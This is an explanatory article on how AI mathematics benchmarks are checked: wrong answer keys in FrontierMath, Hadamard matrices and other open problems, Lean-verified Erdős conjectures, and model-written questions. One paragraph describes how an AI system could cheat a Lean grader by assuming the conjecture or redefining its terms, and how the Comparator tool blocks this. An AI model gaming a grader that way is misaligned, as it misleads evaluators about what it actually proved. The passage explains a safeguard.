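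Models had probably given the recorded answer to many of the FrontierMath problems that Epoch later corrected. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, leaving 125 that none had solved. The audit later found errors in 128 of all 300 problems in those tiers, or, at that rate, about 124 of the 290 private ones. If models had never matched a faulty key, practically every unsolved problem would have been faulty, which is hard to believe. They may have matched some faulty keys by taking a missing assumption for granted, as the problem's author had.

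But wrong keys could still explain some of the failures that looked like a lack of ability. Epoch picked ten of those 125 problems at random, and GPT-5 failed all ten in 100 extra tries each. If even half of the faulty problems were among the 125, about five of the ten had errors, and the extra tries on those may have been pointless.

### How to check a key

The best check on an answer key is to have someone who has not seen it solve the question. If the two answers agree, a mistake is unlikely unless both people misread the question in the same way. This is practical for a GPQA question, but Naskręcki estimates that a FrontierMath problem like his would take a mathematician at least a month. At a month each, solving all 50 Tier 4 problems once would take more than four years of expert work. Reviewing a mathematical proof is also slow, usually taking half a year or more according to Howlett.

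Authors can catch some errors themselves by reaching the answer a second way. For the question about seven people around a table, a formula gives 144 seatings. A program that checks all 720 possible seatings, counting rotations as the same, also finds 144 that meet the condition. This catches algebra mistakes but not a misunderstanding of the question, which would affect both calculations.

Computation is especially good at finding answers that an author has missed. A program that tried every pair of numbers up to 10 would have found 9 and 2 instantly. But a program can only search a limited range, and many of FrontierMath's answers are very large numbers. For those, the author can use a program to test the formula on small examples but has to trust the formula for the large one. The program may also have bugs, as Epoch's list of errors shows.

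In mathematics, a formal proof removes most of the remaining doubt. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a proof that passes is correct. But it proves only the statement as written. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless formula can mean something different from what its author intended and still have a valid proof. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of open conjectures, uses Lean throughout. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements came from an existing Google project and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch's staff found these fairly simple and have reviewed them, but they say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. Chemistry and history have no equivalent check, because their answers depend on evidence that Lean cannot verify.

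AI review has become the cheapest way to check answer keys, and it seems to work well where models are already strong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a University of Colorado Boulder study dated 1 December. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Models have long scored near the top of MMLU, so when a dozen of them agree on an answer there, they are very probably right.

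Models are less reliable on questions they find hard, as when CoDiQ's AI verifier labelled sound questions unsolvable. On FrontierMath, the AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems, but the final count of faulty problems was 42 per cent, so human reviewers evidently found faults that the flags had missed. The greater danger is that test writers will change keys to match the answers models agree on. They would then delete or alter the questions that an expert gets right and every model gets wrong, which are the questions a hard test is meant to include.

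### Corrected scores and rankings

These errors are arguably repairable. Epoch fixed 135 of the 147 faulty problems, *HLE-Verified* repaired more than a thousand questions, and those corrections last. Rankings may also stay correct even when scores are wrong. If models never match a wrong key, each model's score is its true score multiplied by (1 − e), so the better model still ranks higher.

The evidence for this is fairly good on Humanity's Last Exam. If each of the eight models gained between 7 and 10 points on the revised version, two of them could have changed places only if their original scores were within 3 points of each other. The organisers' first clean-up in 2025 also changed scores little. Comparing the two versions of FrontierMath is not a clear test, because Claude Fable 5 appeared at about the same time as the new keys.

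However, errors in the answer key narrow the gap between models' scores, which makes a real difference harder to detect. If 42 per cent of the keys are wrong, two models that solve 90 and 80 per cent of the problems with correct keys would score 52 and 46 per cent overall. On a test of 290 problems, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 points.

Faults in grading can also hurt some models more than others. When Ballon and colleagues switched from the older grading program to the newer one, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place among five models. On the hardest problems, the older program scored three models 7 to 12 points lower than the newer one did, and the other two 2 to 4 points higher. It often failed to recognise correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and this lowered some models' scores more than others'.

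The level of the scores also matters more here than the rankings. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 38 per cent on Tier 4. If none of its answers matched a faulty key, it solved 87 per cent of the sound problems in the first three tiers and 61 per cent of those in Tier 4. The true figures were probably lower, since models do sometimes match faulty keys. But faulty problems could account for up to 85 per cent of the unsolved half of the first three tiers, so that half may be weak evidence that experts could still stump a leading model.

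## Can an expert set a question when nobody knows the answer?

An expert can set such a question by asking for something nobody has found yet and supplying a way to recognise it. There is then no answer key that could be wrong. The expert doesn't have to be able to solve the question, and some of the mathematicians who set such questions in 2026 had already tried and failed.

### A grid of 446,224 signs

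A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) starts with the rows + + and + −, where the signs stand for 1 and −1. Arranging four copies of this grid in a square, with the signs reversed in the bottom right copy, gives a larger grid with the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. Any two of these rows agree in two places and differ in two, so their products add up to zero.

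The number of rows is the matrix's order. Beyond 2, the order has to be a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 works. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest order for which nobody had found a Hadamard matrix (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). A 668 × 668 grid has 446,224 entries, and the number of ways to fill it with signs has more than 134,000 digits.

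Checking a proposed grid H is easy. The program multiplies H by its transpose, which is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. The entry in row i and column j of the product is the total for rows i and j, so the program checks that it is 668 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. This covers 222,778 pairs of rows and takes about 149 million small multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds.

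On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X a Hadamard matrix of order 668 found with two collaborators and the AI model Claude. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes saving the post as a text file and checking the matrix on a phone with about 20 lines of Python written by an AI coding tool. The team also supplied matrices for the other eleven orders below 2000 for which none was known, and Egan and colleagues verified all twelve.

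The team did not explain how they had found the matrices. Egan and colleagues worked out that the order-668 matrix is built from four sequences of 166 signs each, with a border four entries wide. If each sequence is rotated by the same number of places, from 1 to 165, and multiplied term by term by its original, the four totals add up to −4. Even with this structure there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible choices of sequences, so nobody could have tried them all. Egan and colleagues found evidence in some of the other matrices that the team had restricted its search to unusual sequences, but they found none at order 668. The check therefore shows that the answer is right, but not how much of the work was a new idea and how much was computing power.

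### Choosing problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and added the order 668 matrix in February. Mathematicians proposed problems from their own research that people had seriously tried to solve, and wrote a checker for each. Epoch asked only that a solution would interest mathematicians and that a program could test it. It did not look for problems that AI systems got wrong.

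For some problems the solver has to produce a single object. In one, it was a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M23. M23 is one of 26 exceptional groups, and it was the last without a known polynomial. Testing a given polynomial is quick, but even large, highly optimised searches had not found one that worked.

Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and a program can't test infinitely many cases. Here the solver submits an algorithm, and the checker runs it on numbers too large for a search and for which nobody has a construction. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a checker may also accept strong numerical evidence. For example, experts believe that nobody could factor certain large numbers within a set time without a general breakthrough. A program that did so would pass, even without a proof that its method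 always works.

The mathematicians also estimated that between 2 and 100 people had seriously attempted each problem, and that the person best placed to solve it would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of success. They stressed that their time estimates might be no better than noise.

A checker can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists, so some of the questions may have no answer. Epoch aimed for problems whose contributors gave at least an 80 per cent chance that a solution existed in a form the checker could handle. By July 2026, when the set was growing to 50 problems, Epoch thought that probably between 10 and 40 per cent were unsolvable. It excluded questions that most experts expect to have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could learn anything about a solver from its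 failure to find one.

### Which problems AI has solved

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but made little progress on the open problems themselves. They sometimes recognised that a problem was open and gave up.

The first solution came in March. The problem concerned hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points and a list of groups of those points. For any choice of groups, the count is the number of points that belong to exactly one chosen group. If the points are a, b and c and the groups are {a, b} and {b, c}, choosing one group gives a count of two. Choosing both also gives two, because b is in both and doesn't count. The task in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* was to find a hypergraph with at least 66 points, each in some group, for which no choice gives a count above a stated limit. With twenty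 groups there are about a million possible choices, so a program can check an answer by trying them all.

Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had conjectured with Paul Larson in 2019 that such hypergraphs exist. They couldn't prove it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that three other models could then solve the problem at least some of the time. Brian called it "an exciting solution" and planned to publish it. Epoch AI removed the problem from the set in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough.

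In late July David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved another problem, this one about the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers, an alternative number system used in number theory. In August a team of people working with AI found a polynomial for M23. One member said it would probably be impossible to cleanly separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day Epoch provisionally credited the order-668 matrix to AI. In September it added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but hadn't worked alone, and applied the label to several problems.

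Epoch withdrew some unsolved problems because their checkers were not good enough. In July it withdrew one about surfaces and one that asked for a method to decide whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once, because their checkers might miss correct solutions. Epoch had rated the knot problem a potential breakthrough. In September it withdrew another problem because the counterexample, if there is one, might be too large to check.

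### Questions that no example can settle

Many famous questions have no object to check. In 1931 Paul Erdős, then 18, asked how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two selections from them have the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both qualify, and the second has a smaller largest number. Powers of two show that the largest number need not exceed half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n gets.

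No single set could refute this, since one could always choose a smaller fraction. A refutation requires a proof that sets exist below every fraction. Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* quotes the mathematician Dan Romik making a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. A program could test a proposed counterexample to it, but a proof of it would not fit the format of Open Problems.

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 conjectures, avoids this problem by requiring proofs in Lean. Unlike Open Problems, it can include conjectures that turn out to be false, because a system can prove either the conjecture or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a conjecture might still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions.

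Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. But an AI system could cheat by adding the conjecture as an assumption, or by redefining one of its terms to make it trivial. A second program, Comparator, guards against this. It holds a trusted copy of the conjecture and requires the submission to prove exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an environment that the AI system can't tamper with.

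### When the formal statement means something else

Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the question somebody meant to ask. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of problem 741, which is outside their 68 and depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of all whole numbers that belong to it.

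For some sets, this share never settles on one value as one counts higher. A formal statement can require the share to settle, or use the highest or lowest level it keeps returning to. An earlier AI system disproved the first version and proved the second, both with valid proofs, while the third remains open. All three versions look reasonable to someone who reads only the word "density".

Some questions also need rewording before anyone can prove or disprove them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Bloom and Adamczewski replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

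Translating the proof into Lean can be harder still. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about points one unit apart, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A system might therefore solve a problem but score zero because it ran out of money during the translation.

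### Two out of sixty-eight

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, within 72 hours and the $300 budget. It had no internet access but could use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent with its two solutions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. In the same run, Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about sums by constructing sets below every fraction of 2ⁿ, but this didn't count because it cost $405.

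If one model solves two conjectures and another solves none, that is weak evidence that the first is better. A model with a 3 per cent chance of solving each conjecture would still solve none about one time in eight. The repeated attempts are more informative. Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. The other models had the same budget and solved neither.

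The low score was also a poor guide to how long the problems would stay unsolved. Epoch's additional attempts brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI, which meant a quarter were gone in about two months. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, which don't count towards any model's score because only Epoch's own runs do. Bloom had picked the 68 as the open Erdős problems that seemed most difficult and interesting.

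### Judging difficulty afterwards

An open problem may be one that few people have tried to solve. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and forgotten until his website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Two specialists had failed for years to solve Brian's hypergraph problem, but within weeks several models could solve it.

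In Epoch's commentary, Bloom adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until somebody found a short proof. Daniel Litt, another mathematician on the editorial board, thinks many of the Open Problems can be evaluated only in retrospect, especially those that ask solvers to beat an existing record. He also says nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated. If between 5 and 20 of the 50 problems have no solution, a system that has solved 35 might have solved every problem it could or have up to ten left.

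Scores are hard to compare too. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch retires it, because later systems could look up the solution, so it reports which problems have been solved and gives no percentages for individual models. Erdős's conjectures will present a similar problem when the solutions enter training data, though Epoch can then compare models on the conjectures that remain.

Suitable questions are also scarce. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on its podcast that different mathematicians can write problems at the same time, but the bottleneck is "having the idea for the problem". The problem has to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by a program, and Burnham didn't think AI systems were very good at finding such problems. Hadamard matrices are an unusually convenient exception. After the August results, an author could ask for order 2396, now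 the smallest order with no known matrix, and reuse the same 20 lines of code. Egan and colleagues list 95 open orders up to 10,000. They also constructed matrices at sixteen previously open orders while writing their paper, so an author who chose one of those would have had a much easier question than expected.

### Letting the models write the questions

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, try to remove this dependence on human ideas. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which the usual tests can no longer measure progress because people can't do at least one of four things: reliably write hard enough questions, verify the answer key, judge a complete answer, or tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

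Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, has AI models write questions, answer them and criticize each other's answers. An answer stands until somebody shows a specific error in it. One question in the previous section was about pairs for which m² + n² is a multiple of mn − 1. If a model answered that there are only four pairs, a critic could point to 9 and 2. A judge could confirm the error by checking that 85 is 5 × 17, without knowing the full solution.

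A model first writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may then object that the answer contains an error, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer leaves out steps a judge would need to check it. If judges uphold one objection, the question is dropped. This guards against a model writing nonsense that nobody can answer.

The other models then answer the questions that survive, and the author must either accept each answer or identify an error. Models not involved in the dispute act as judges. If they disagree, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decide, using any tools they like. The answering model loses if it gives up or if the judges uphold an objection to its answer.

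Marro and colleagues turn these wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations do. The chance that an answer stands is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the model answering, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder this question is than that model's usual ones. If β equals α + δ, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if β is 1 higher than α + δ, and to 95 per cent if β is 3 higher. A program estimates all three quantities from the results, so nobody labels the questions by difficulty.

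### Eight models

The experiment covered eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. Running the models cost about $3,300, including earlier trials. The human judges spent about 90 hours, or roughly 15 minutes per question, compared with two hours of expert time per question in GPQA.

The ratings predicted results on questions left out of the calculation with 92 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent for a baseline. They also correlated with the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions at between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the models fell into a leading group of four, a middle group of three, and GPT-3.5 at the bottom. Putting these groups in the right order and shuffling the models at random within each would give an average correlation of 0.83. The competition results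 are therefore good evidence that the method can tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but little evidence that it can rank the leading models, which is what a new benchmark would be for.

The results on judging are stronger. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with one of the models, even GPT-3.5, the final rankings hardly changed. Finding errors also seemed much easier than avoiding them. According to a newer model, GPT-5.4, the eight models were correct on 88 to 96 per cent of objections, while 16 to 99 per cent of their own answers were correct. This supports the idea that people could judge models that are better mathematicians than they are. However, qualified people could still settle every dispute in the experiment, so it can't show what happens when even the single disputed step is too hard for them.

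The screening also doesn't let a model write questions far beyond its own ability, because the model's own answer must survive every attack. An answer can survive because it is right or because all the critics make the same mistake. When two answers to the same question had both not been proved wrong, they contradicted each other 4 per cent of the time, which means that at least one was wrong or the question was faulty. Among the leading models the share was at most 0.4 per cent, but comparing answers can't detect errors the models share.

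Models that were stronger solvers also tended to be stronger authors, with a correlation of 0.69, but some were better at stumping others than their own answers would suggest. Part of this difference may reflect skill at finding faults, because an author's rating depends on both the questions it writes and the errors it spots in the replies.
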